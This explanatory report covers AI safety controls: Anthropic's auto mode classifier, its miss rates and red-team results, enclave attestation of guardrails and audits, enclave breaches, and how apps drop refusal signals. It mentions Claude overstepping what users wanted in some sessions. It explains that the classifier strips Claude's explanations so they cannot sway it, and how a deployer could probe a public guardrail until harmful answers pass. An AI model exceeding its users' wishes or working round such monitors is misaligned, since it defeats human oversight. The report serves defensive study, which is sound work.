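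Users who approve 97% of commands may still be reading them, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But reading them takes a lot of time. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to check, a user would spend about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command. Like the factory workers, these users stand to lose something of their own, and many still decide that the check isn't worth the time.

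To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

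Anthropic then showed the same commands to a safety classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier allowed. Adding tired human reviewers to the classifier would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

### How auto mode works

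Anthropic built the classifier into a setting called auto mode, which it made the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In auto mode, Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because programmers can review those changes later with version control software. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

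The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages Claude has read, because they may contain prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack the agent).

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%. But the second stage also missed more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

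Anthropic accepted the extra misses because it wanted to win over people who were running with no checks. A false alarm rate of 8.5% would have given those users a good reason to turn auto mode off too. Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. A blocked action doesn't normally stop the work, because Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task. In August, Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the extra text that the classifier processes.

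Auto mode sets aside any existing rule that would let Claude run arbitrary code, such as one allowing any Python command. Otherwise, the actions most able to cause damage would skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply. The user's settings file does not change, and the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Users probably accept this more easily because they don't lose settings they have built up over months. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

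Auto mode goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. At that point Claude is either stuck on a task that the classifier misunderstands or repeatedly trying something it shouldn't, and a person needs to find out which. Users are also more likely to read prompts properly when they appear this rarely. When Claude Code is running without a user interface, it can't ask anyone, so it stops.

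There are some actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Like a machine's setup mode, this gives the user a legitimate way to do an unusual task without switching off the safeguard for everything else.

### How far to trust the results

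Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when users let Claude work for longer. The study of paid testers is the strongest evidence because it tested people and the classifier on the same planted commands. But the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers protecting their own files might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Correcting for both effects would change the exact figures, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that it would probably remain.

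Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

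In another test, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This shows little about auto mode's effect, because even without it, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

The classifier still misses some dangerous actions, and the miss rate varies by test. It missed 11% of the commands in the study of paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier, which missed 12% of Apollo's attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. The earlier figure of 17% may be the most relevant to ordinary use, because it came from actions Claude had really tried to take. But that figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed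 the classifier since. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

Whether auto mode makes a user safer therefore depends on what that user was doing before. Someone who had bypassed every prompt becomes much safer, but Anthropic acknowledges that someone who actually read each command may be worse off. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

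The new default also doesn't automatically reach the people who need it most. Users who had already chosen a different setting may see a one-time invitation to switch, and those with a pinned default see no change. The most direct test of the approach would be whether fewer sessions now start with the checks bypassed, but Anthropic's August announcement gives only the 25% figure from before the change. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. That supports Anthropic's account of why people remove the prompts, but it is one customer's experience reported in a vendor's announcement.

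People seem to pay more attention when they have something more substantial to review. Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users see a plan once per task, in ordinary language, when they are already thinking about what they want. This suggests that designers should ask people to make fewer, larger decisions and let software handle the individual commands.

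People may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure does not show that they are good at spotting danger. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in a plan, as it did with the single commands, and counting how many people notice. Even a careful review would leave some risk, because Claude may come up with a dangerous command after the user has approved the plan.

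## Choosing where a control runs, and proving that it ran

Some operators will switch a control off even when it causes them little trouble. A designer can sometimes prevent this by putting the control where the operator can't reach it. The table compares five places to put a control. "Provider" means the firm that runs a model for others, usually its developer.

| Place | Who can remove the control | Who would notice | Main cost |
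|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | The provider, or anyone at all if the weights are public | The provider, if it hosts the model; otherwise usually nobody | Changing the control means retraining the model |
| Provider's servers | The provider | The provider, from its own logs | Computing for every request, and users' privacy |
| Deployer's app | The deployer, often with one setting | The deployer, if it monitors the control | Each deployer has to build and maintain its own |
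| User's device | The user, or whoever manages the device | The user, if anyone | Limited computing power, and updates that may stop |
| Output | Anyone who handles the file or text | Someone who knew to expect a mark | A mark can reveal AI content but can't block a harmful answer |

Where a control should run depends partly on whom it is meant to restrain. An approval prompt on the user's own device suits a user who wants protection from an agent's mistakes, but it is a poor way to stop a user who intends harm, because that user can turn it off. Hardware can at least protect an agent from other software on the same device. *AgenTEE* (Haddadi, 2026) reports doing this on Arm processors with less than 5.15% overhead.

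A control on the provider's servers, such as Anthropic's streaming classifier, keeps working even if a deployer is careless, because every request has to pass through it. The provider can also improve the classifier for every app at once, including apps that nobody has updated in years. Attackers can't download the classifier to study it.

None of this helps with a self-hosted model, such as those SentinelLABS found in its internet scan, because the requests never reach the provider. A firm that serves its own model to customers can check who they are and watch for misuse, but Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can generally do this for open-weight models. Safety training is part of the weights, so a self-hosted model starts with it, but a deployer can weaken it by accident because even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can bring out harmful behaviour.

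### What central control costs

The most obvious drawback is less privacy. To run a check, the provider has to process what users write, and some checks work only if somebody keeps a record. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. For example, an attacker might split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

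Anthropic required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data and that more of them are looking to open models. A strict retention rule could therefore push customers towards models on which no provider can enforce a control.

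OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns of misuse across related requests while the records stay on the customer's own systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff can't read the content but receive a limited signal that gives the type of activity, and that a customer who disputes it can choose to share details in an appeal. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), by late November OpenAI had made the system available to only a small group of companies, and Anthropic had opened a test version of a system that also lets customers keep their own data.

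Central control also makes every app depend on the same service. Suppose a model and a separate safety check are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. An app that needs both to answer will be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours if it needed only the model.

Dependence on one firm is also a commercial risk. In November 2026, OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many AI providers, disconnected the provider Phala after evidence of a security breach. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November. OpenRouter had a good reason, but a firm with that much control could disconnect other providers for worse reasons.

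### How attestation works

A deployer that runs its own filter avoids some of these drawbacks, but its users can't tell whether the filter is on. Attestation is meant to solve this with a statement, signed by hardware, that shows which program ran. It relies on two technologies.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that the computer's owner can't look into or alter while a program is running there. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file or message. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible.

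Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use these to prove that an agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, their word for a safety filter. Their system works as follows:

1. The deployer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and publishes the wrapper's source code. Everything that enters or leaves the agent has to pass through the wrapper.
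2. The enclave loads the wrapper, and the hardware calculates a hash of it. This hash is the measurement, *m*.
3. The wrapper loads the deployer's private agent, including its system prompt. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the deployer can keep it secret.
4. A user sends a request, *x*. The agent works on it, the guardrail checks the work, and the wrapper produces a response, *r*.
5. The wrapper hashes the request and response together: *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
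6. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a secret key that the deployer can't obtain.
7. The user checks the signature against the enclave maker's public certificate, compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, and hashes the request and response again to compare the result with *d*.

If the deployer changes a line of the guardrail, *m* will no longer match. If it edits the answer afterwards, *d* won't match, and if it forges the document, the signature check will fail.

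The comparison in step 7 works only if the user can find out what *m* should be. The deployer therefore needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same program and so the same hash. Without one, a user can see that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*).

### Testing Proof-of-Guardrail

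Jin and colleagues consider the threat of a deployer that advertises a guardrail but skips it, misconfigures it or runs a weaker version, whether through negligence or malice. They assume the deployer wants to keep its agent secret and that there is no auditor everyone trusts. They do not try to hide the conversation from the deployer. They trust Amazon, whose cloud service supplied the enclave, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key.

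They built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the agent's response 100 times. The checks caught all 210 attempts. This shows that they assembled the system correctly, but it is weak evidence that the system would stop a skilled attacker who looks for a way around the enclave.

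Running inside the enclave made each step 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the agent took an average of 2.8 seconds to write a response instead of 2.1, and the safety check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42. Signing the document added about 100 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. Times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough, but few people chatting with a bot would mind a delay of this size.

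The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, compared with $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month, for a basic one. It cost 18.5 times as much mainly because the enclave has to hold all of the guardrail's software, including an operating system, in memory. The difference might put off a hobbyist, but it is probably a small expense for a business, and a business that already rents a larger server would see a smaller increase.

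### Why a guardrail that ran may not have helped

A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the answer can still be unsafe because guardrails make mistakes. Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of two guardrails. One of them, Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Of the examples it passed, 87% were safe.

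Those figures imply that about 22% of the examples were unsafe. Learning that Llama Guard 3 had run and passed an example would therefore have lowered the chance that the example was unsafe from about 22% to 13%. A user who read the proof as a guarantee would still be wrong about one time in eight. The other guardrail, a fact-checker called Loki, did worse by this measure. When it passed a statement as factual, it was right 74% of the time.

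A dishonest deployer can do more damage than these averages suggest. Because the guardrail has to be public, the deployer can run a copy privately and try different wordings until a harmful answer gets through. A financial news bot could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached. A provider can avoid this by keeping its classifier secret on its own servers, but then users have no published code to compare with the measurement.

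*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses a possible compromise in which a language model inside an enclave inspects private code and publishes a safety score tied to the code's hash. Users would not need to see the code, but they would have to trust the model's assessment.

The private agent is another weak point. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text that can't run as a program, such as a system prompt.

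In their tests, Llama Guard 3 also ran outside the enclave, on a service that the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation therefore covered the code that requested a verdict and acted on it, but not the model that gave the verdict. Users had to trust that service separately.

Jin and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Telegram. A user asks a bot whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and tells it to attest its answer. The bot advises against the investment and adds a summary that includes the line "tee_verified: true". A dishonest bot could print the same line, so the user has to request the full signed document and check it with separate software. This version also leaves the user's question out of the hash, so the document shows that the guardrail handled the answer but not which question it answered.

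### Attestable audits

Attestation can also prove that a model took a safety test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for a provider that won't reveal its model and an auditor that won't reveal its test questions, which the provider could otherwise train the model to answer. It has three steps:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, the provider makes a smaller, less precise version inside an enclave. The hardware signs a record that links the hashes of the two versions.
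2. The provider and the auditor each send encrypted material to a fresh enclave, which runs the test. The hardware signs a record linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
3. An enclave that serves users loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the record. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the model, its score, the question and the answer.

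This shows the user that the model answering earned a particular score, though nobody may have checked the answer itself. Proof-of-Guardrail shows that a check ran on the answer but gives no information about how the underlying model behaves. A deployer could offer both.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), which AI models normally run on, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores. The same number of tokens cost $0.12 on a GPU, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 matches the ordinary server's cost relative to the GPU, which excludes the added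 cost of the enclave.

Shrinking the model also changed its results. The reduced version got 51.4% of questions right on a general knowledge test, while the full-precision version got 58.9%. The two versions gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%. If a provider audits a reduced model but deploys the full one, users have to accept audit results that only approximate the deployed model's behavior, and similar scores on one test don't guarantee similar scores on another.

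Newer hardware has removed most of the performance loss. GPUs can now run in a confidential mode that extends the enclave's protection to the chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of only 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 chips with well-chosen settings, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and a deployer without their expertise might well see a loss closer to that of the standard settings.

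### A real audit in an enclave

Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test of this kind on a leading company's private model. The test used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In a 2024 pilot, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had tried an earlier version of the software on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of test data.

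AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted a set of private prompts. The prompts and Google's model went into an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and AVERI then decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of private prompts on the same model.

The test fell short of the design in three ways. Google could not rewrite all of its software with public components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation on Google's cloud. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google on several points, although an enclave is meant to let an auditor check a computer without trusting its owner.

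The test also gave ordinary users of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite no way to check that the model answering them is the one AVERI tested, because it included no equivalent of the third step in Schnabl and colleagues' design. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle to wider use is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost.

### Attestation on people's phones

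The largest consumer systems use attestation to protect privacy rather than to prove that a guardrail ran. Apple has used it for AI requests since 2024, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces an extension to Google's data centres. WhatsApp uses it for message summaries and, since Meta's announcement in May 2026, for private chats with Meta AI.

WhatsApp does the checking for its users. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the phone requests an attestation, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with a public log kept by another company, Cloudflare. If anything fails to match, the phone doesn't send the message. This is a much better design than asking people to verify a document in a chat window, which hardly anyone would do regularly.

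However, the phone's checks can go out of date. The app's code specifies the oldest version of the server's security software that the phone should accept, so a copy of the app that no longer gets updates could keep accepting versions that newer copies reject as unsafe.

Meta runs safety classifiers inside the enclave, so it can block harmful answers without reading the chats. Christakis and Swire (2026) note in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta never sees which requests the classifiers refused. It can't review individual conversations for mistakes unless a user reports one. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

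Outsiders can check only part of Meta's safety system. Meta gives eligible researchers the program code but keeps the models and system prompts private. It logs a hash of each, so researchers can tell that Meta has changed a prompt but not whether the new one is weaker.

### Where attestation has failed

An enclave protects users only if the software around it is sound. Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine WhatsApp's system. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system read a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used that file to load a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the attestation.

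Another problem was that nothing tied an attestation to a particular connection. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in each attestation, so an old one no longer works. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly addressed four, and left eight minor ones unresolved, with a written justification for each.

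Smaller providers have had break-ins. The researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. His results led OpenRouter to disconnect Phala, whose whole business is running models in enclaves. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks the enclave should have stopped the leak if it had been used properly.

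At another provider, NEAR AI, the enclave was working, but the program inside it, a public tool for running models called SGLang, was vulnerable. NEAR AI had not set a password on SGLang's administrative functions, and in November an attacker reached one of them through a second bug and ran malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but missed both flaws that let the attacker exploit it. Making code public helps only if someone competent reads it, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers share.

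A smaller program is easier to check. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a gateway in which only 851 lines of code handle the content of requests and responses. Those lines run in an enclave, and everything else, such as billing, stays outside. A program on the user's side checks the enclave's attestation before it sends anything. In a test, two AI coding agents looked for ten faults the researchers had planted in the gateway's code. One found eight and the other found all ten.

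This gateway adds about six milliseconds to each request. It blocked all four kinds of attack in the tests, including one in which the gateway's operator rewrites a command on its way to a coding agent. It also passes on each provider's messages without converting them to another format, so a refusal code should reach the deployer's app without being mistranslated.

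## Writing safety signals that old software cannot silently drop

A refusal code can reach an app intact and still have no effect because the app is older than the code. Internet engineers have faced the same problem for decades, since they can't update everyone's software at once. Email encryption is a well-measured example.

### How a device strips encryption from email

Mail servers originally sent every message as plain text. In 2002, engineers added STARTTLS, an optional command that switches a connection to encryption:

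1. The sending server connects and asks which features the receiving server supports.
2. The receiving server returns a list. If it can encrypt, the list includes STARTTLS.
3. The sending server issues the STARTTLS command, the two servers set up encryption, and the message follows.
4. If STARTTLS isn't on the list, or the setup fails, the sending server usually sends the message unencrypted.

The fourth step lets new servers exchange mail with old ones. But the list travels as plain text, so a device between the servers can delete STARTTLS from it or overwrite the command with a row of Xs. The sending server can't tell whether this happened or the other server is old and never supported encryption. Nobody has a reason to investigate, because the message still arrives.

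*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, describes an April 2015 scan of the internet for this kind of tampering. The researchers tried to start encryption with millions of mail servers and looked for mangled versions of the command in the replies. They found 41,405 affected servers. In seven countries, more than a fifth of the mail sent to Gmail over one week came from these servers.

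| Country | Share of mail to Gmail that came from affected servers |
|---|---|
| Tunisia | 96.1% |
| Iraq | 25.6% |
| Papua New Guinea | 25.0% |
| Nepal | 24.3% |
| Kenya | 24.1% |
| Uganda | 23.3% |
| Lesotho | 20.3% |

The true figures may have been higher, because a device that deletes the command completely leaves nothing for a scan to find.

Many of the people responsible probably meant no harm. Nearly all the tampering matched the behaviour of certain Cisco firewalls, which overwrite the command so that they can inspect mail for attacks. Cisco's documentation did not discuss the effect on encryption, so an administrator who turned on mail inspection may not have known that it disabled encryption. The digital rights group EFF also described internet providers in the US and Thailand stripping the command from their customers' mail.

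Encryption has spread since then. Between April 2015 and February 2025, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing messages rose from 80% to 98%, and the share of incoming messages rose from 60% to 99%, according to Google's *Email encryption in transit*. Stripped mail counts as unencrypted, so stripping can now affect at most about 2% of Gmail's traffic.

However, *Extended Hell(o)* (Blechschmidt, 2023) reports that all 46 mail providers in one study would still send mail unencrypted. A provider that refused could not deliver mail to anyone who can't encrypt. As recently as February 2025, Gmail could not encrypt any of its mail to softbank.jp in Japan or tiscali.it in Italy.

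### Remembering who requires encryption

One remedy is for the sender to keep a record of what the receiver supports. Under a standard called HSTS, a website instructs the browser to use only encrypted connections for a set period, such as a year. If a later connection appears to offer no encryption, the browser stops. An attacker can still interfere with the first visit, before the browser has stored the instruction, so browsers include a list of sites that require encryption.

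MTA-STS does the same for email. A domain owner publishes a policy on a secure website, listing the domain's mail servers and how long senders should remember the policy. In "enforce" mode, a sender that follows the standard may deliver a message only if it can encrypt the connection and verify the server's identity. In "testing" mode, it makes the same checks but may deliver the message even if they fail.

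APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) describes a test of nine mail services. The tester set up a mail server with an "enforce" policy but turned off its encryption, which looks the same to a sender as stripping. Only Gmail, Outlook.com and Proton Mail refused to deliver, and Gmail refused only later messages. It delivered the first one unencrypted because it fetched the policy in the background to avoid delaying the mail. Tuta Mail advertised support for the standard but delivered the message anyway.

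Few domains use MTA-STS. URIports, which sells MTA-STS monitoring, counted policies on 7,377 of the top million domains in January 2026 in *MTA-STS adoption*. About 54% of those, or roughly 0.4% of the million, used "enforce" mode. Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025) found in *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email* that 19.6% of domains checked the recipient's policy before sending email.

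An AI app could use this method because it calls a known provider. If every finished reply from that provider includes a stop code, the app can record this and reject a reply without one. That would catch a gateway that deletes the code, but not one that changes "refusal" to "end_turn". The method is much less useful for pictures, because someone who finds an unmarked picture doesn't know which generator made it and so can't look up whether that generator marks all its pictures.

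### Marking an extension as critical

X.509 is the standard format for the certificates that prove a website's identity. Issuers can add extensions to a certificate, and each extension has a true-or-false flag called "critical". If a program doesn't recognise an extension, it must reject the certificate when the extension is critical, but can otherwise ignore the extension and accept the certificate.

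The issuer can therefore decide in advance how software that does not recognize an extension will treat it. For example, one extension restricts a certificate issuer to particular domains, such as those of a single company. A program that ignored the restriction might accept a fake certificate for a bank, so the standard requires issuers to mark this extension as critical.

An AI provider could attach a similar flag to a refusal. A client library that didn't recognise a critical code would raise an error instead of passing the text to the app. Putting the rule in the library would protect apps whose programmers never thought about refusals.

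But software has to contain the rule before the new signal arrives. X.509 introduced the flag at the same time as extensions, so any program written to read extensions should also support the flag. If a provider added a critical flag to its replies today, existing apps would ignore it, as they do every other field they don't recognise. The flag would protect only apps with a newer library, but in those apps it would also cover safety signals invented later.

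### Signing evidence of a downgrade

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web and email connections. Two programs that use TLS begin by agreeing on a version, and an attacker may try to push them onto an older, weaker one. The designers of TLS 1.3 built in a way to detect this:

1. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but ends up using version 1.2 puts a fixed value in the last eight bytes of a random number that it has to send anyway. The first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD".
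2. In the usual forms of the 1.2 setup, the server signs this number, so an attacker can't change it without invalidating the signature.
3. A client that supports TLS 1.3 knows that the two sides should have agreed on 1.3. If it finds the marker, it ends the connection.
4. An older client treats the whole value as a random number and carries on normally.

A truly random number has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of ending in those eight bytes, so false alarms are not a concern. The marker protects up-to-date programs without breaking old ones, but it can't make old programs safer.

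An AI provider could sign each reply's text together with its stop code. An app could then detect when a gateway had changed "refusal" to "end_turn". Legitimate changes by gateways, such as converting replies to a common format, would also invalidate the signature, so the gateway would have to pass on the signed original alongside its own version, much as LiteLLM keeps the provider's original stop code in a side field. An old app that ignores the stop code would ignore the signature too.

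### Sending meaningless values on purpose

Software can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting anything new. Before version 1.3, a TLS client sent the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to choose the highest version both supported. Many servers and network devices instead broke the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. Thomson and Pauly (2021) report in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170) that the problem was severe enough for TLS 1.3 to abandon this method of choosing a version. They argue that such faults go unnoticed when software rarely encounters new values.

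With GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility), a program regularly adds a randomly chosen, meaningless option to the list it sends. The standard permanently reserves a set of values for these options, so correct software always ignores them. Faulty software fails early, when its maker is more likely to notice and fix the fault.

*Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability* (Pardue, Pauly and Thaler, 2026) explains how a programmer can mishandle unknown values. Suppose values 1 to 4 have meanings, but only 1 and 2 are valid in a given situation. A program that accepts 1 and 2 and reports an error for everything else will also reject 5 when somebody introduces it. The program should accept 1 and 2, report an error for 3 and 4, and ignore any other value.

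Software should ignore an unknown value that signals an optional extra, but ignoring one that signals a refusal is dangerous. An app that ignores an unfamiliar stop code will show a blocked answer as if it were finished. Pardue and colleagues therefore say that senders must never mark a meaningless value as critical.

An AI provider could still use GREASE on optional fields to discourage developers from building gateways that crash when they receive something new. It could also send invented stop codes to test accounts, so that developers could check that their apps report the answer as incomplete.

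Software that tolerates a new field may still not pass it on. Thomson and Pauly note that email and web software generally ignores header fields it doesn't need, but many internet telephone systems have a device in the middle that doesn't ignore unknown fields, so new ones don't reliably reach the other end. An AI gateway that rebuilds every reply in its own format can cause the same problem. A feature may then stay unavailable until the gateway's maker adds support for it.

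### What an old app does with a refusal

Apps written before refusal codes existed often contain logic like this:

```
reply = ask_claude(conversation)
if reply.http_status != 200:
    show("Something went wrong.")
else:
    show(reply.text)
    save_to_history(reply.text)
```

When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the Claude API sets the stop_reason field to "refusal", but the HTTP status is still 200. This app therefore skips its error message, shows the partial answer as if it were finished, and saves it.

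The customer's next question may fail as well, because the app sends the whole conversation with each request, including the part that triggered the refusal. Anthropic warns that the app will keep getting refusals until it removes or rewords that part. The customer could therefore see several broken answers in a row, even after changing the subject.

If the classifier acts before Claude has written anything, the reply contains no text, and an old app that tries to read the first item in the empty list will probably crash. A crash is worse for the customer than a half-finished sentence but easier for the deployer to notice, because it usually appears in the error log.

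A corrected app checks why the answer ended before it treats the text as complete:

```
reply = ask_claude(conversation)
if reply.http_status != 200:
    show("Something went wrong.")
elif reply.stop_reason == "end_turn":
    show(reply.text)
    save_to_history(reply.text)
elif reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
    discard(reply.text)
    remove_last_question_from_history()
    count("refusal")
    show("A safety filter stopped this answer.")
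else:
    count("other stop code")
    show(reply.text + " [This answer may be incomplete.]")
```

A real app also needs branches for other known codes, such as the one for an answer that reached its length limit. The last branch is for codes that don't exist yet. The sample program in an earlier version of Anthropic's own guide handled refusals correctly but treated any code it didn't list as a finished answer. An app built from that sample would repeat the original mistake with the next new safety code. When an unknown code arrives, a warning label is probably enough in a chat window, but an app that acts on the answer, for example by running code, should stop.

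Apps that display text as it arrives also have to remove text from the screen, because the stop code comes near the end of the stream, after the customer has seen the fragment.

A provider cannot always signal a refusal with an error status, which even old apps check for, because a web server sends the status before the content. By the time a classifier stops a streamed answer, the app has already received status 200, which means success. A provider could return an error when it refuses before sending any text, as Anthropic does for requests that fail its input checks. Batch jobs, where an app submits many requests together, don't have this timing problem, but Anthropic still lists a refused request in a batch as "succeeded".

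### How OpenAI and Google return refusals

OpenAI and Google put refusals in different places, which affects how an old app handles them. The last column of the table assumes the app reads only the usual answer field.

| Interface and event | Where the refusal appears | What happens to the answer text | Likely result in an old app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: classifier stops the reply | stop_reason is "refusal" | Empty or cut off | Crash, or a fragment shown as finished |
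| OpenAI: model refuses | A separate content part of type "refusal" | The explanation is in a "refusal" field instead of a "text" field | Blank answer or crash |
| OpenAI: filter stops the reply | The reason for an incomplete response is "content_filter" | Possibly cut off | Possibly a fragment shown as finished |
| Google: prompt blocked | promptFeedback gives a reason | No answer at all | Blank answer or crash |
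| Google: answer blocked | finishReason gives a reason | The answer has no content | Blank answer or crash |

The OpenAI rows describe its Responses interface. OpenAI gives a model's refusal its own content type, so an app that looks only for text can't mistake the refusal for an answer. Google Cloud leaves the content field unset when a filter blocks an answer. Like Claude's refusals, Google's blocked requests return status 200, according to a reply on its developer forum (*FinishReason*). But developers are more likely to notice a problem when their app has nothing to show than when it shows half an answer. Google's approach therefore seems safer for old software, at least for replies that arrive all at once.

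These differences also make it easy for a gateway to mistranslate a refusal. A shared format would help. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) specifies one in which every reply must have a status field and a field for the reasons it is incomplete. An automatic test can then catch a gateway that leaves out either field, but it can't check whether the values are right or whether the app reads them.

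### A marker the app has to send back

People are more likely to preserve a signal if their software needs it for something else. Thomson and Pauly give the example of email headers, which carry delivery information as well as optional extras. A mail program can't work without code to read headers, so programmers quickly notice if that code is broken.

The Claude API has a safety signal that works partly like this. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that lets another Claude model answer when a classifier stops the first one. The reply then contains a fallback marker where the second model takes over. The marker names both models and gives the refusal category, if there is one.

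When the app sends the conversation back with the next question, it must return the marker in the same place. The conversation may also contain thinking blocks, which hold a model's reasoning. The API uses the marker's position to validate the thinking blocks around it. If an app deletes or moves the marker but sends back thinking blocks from both sides of it, the API rejects the request.

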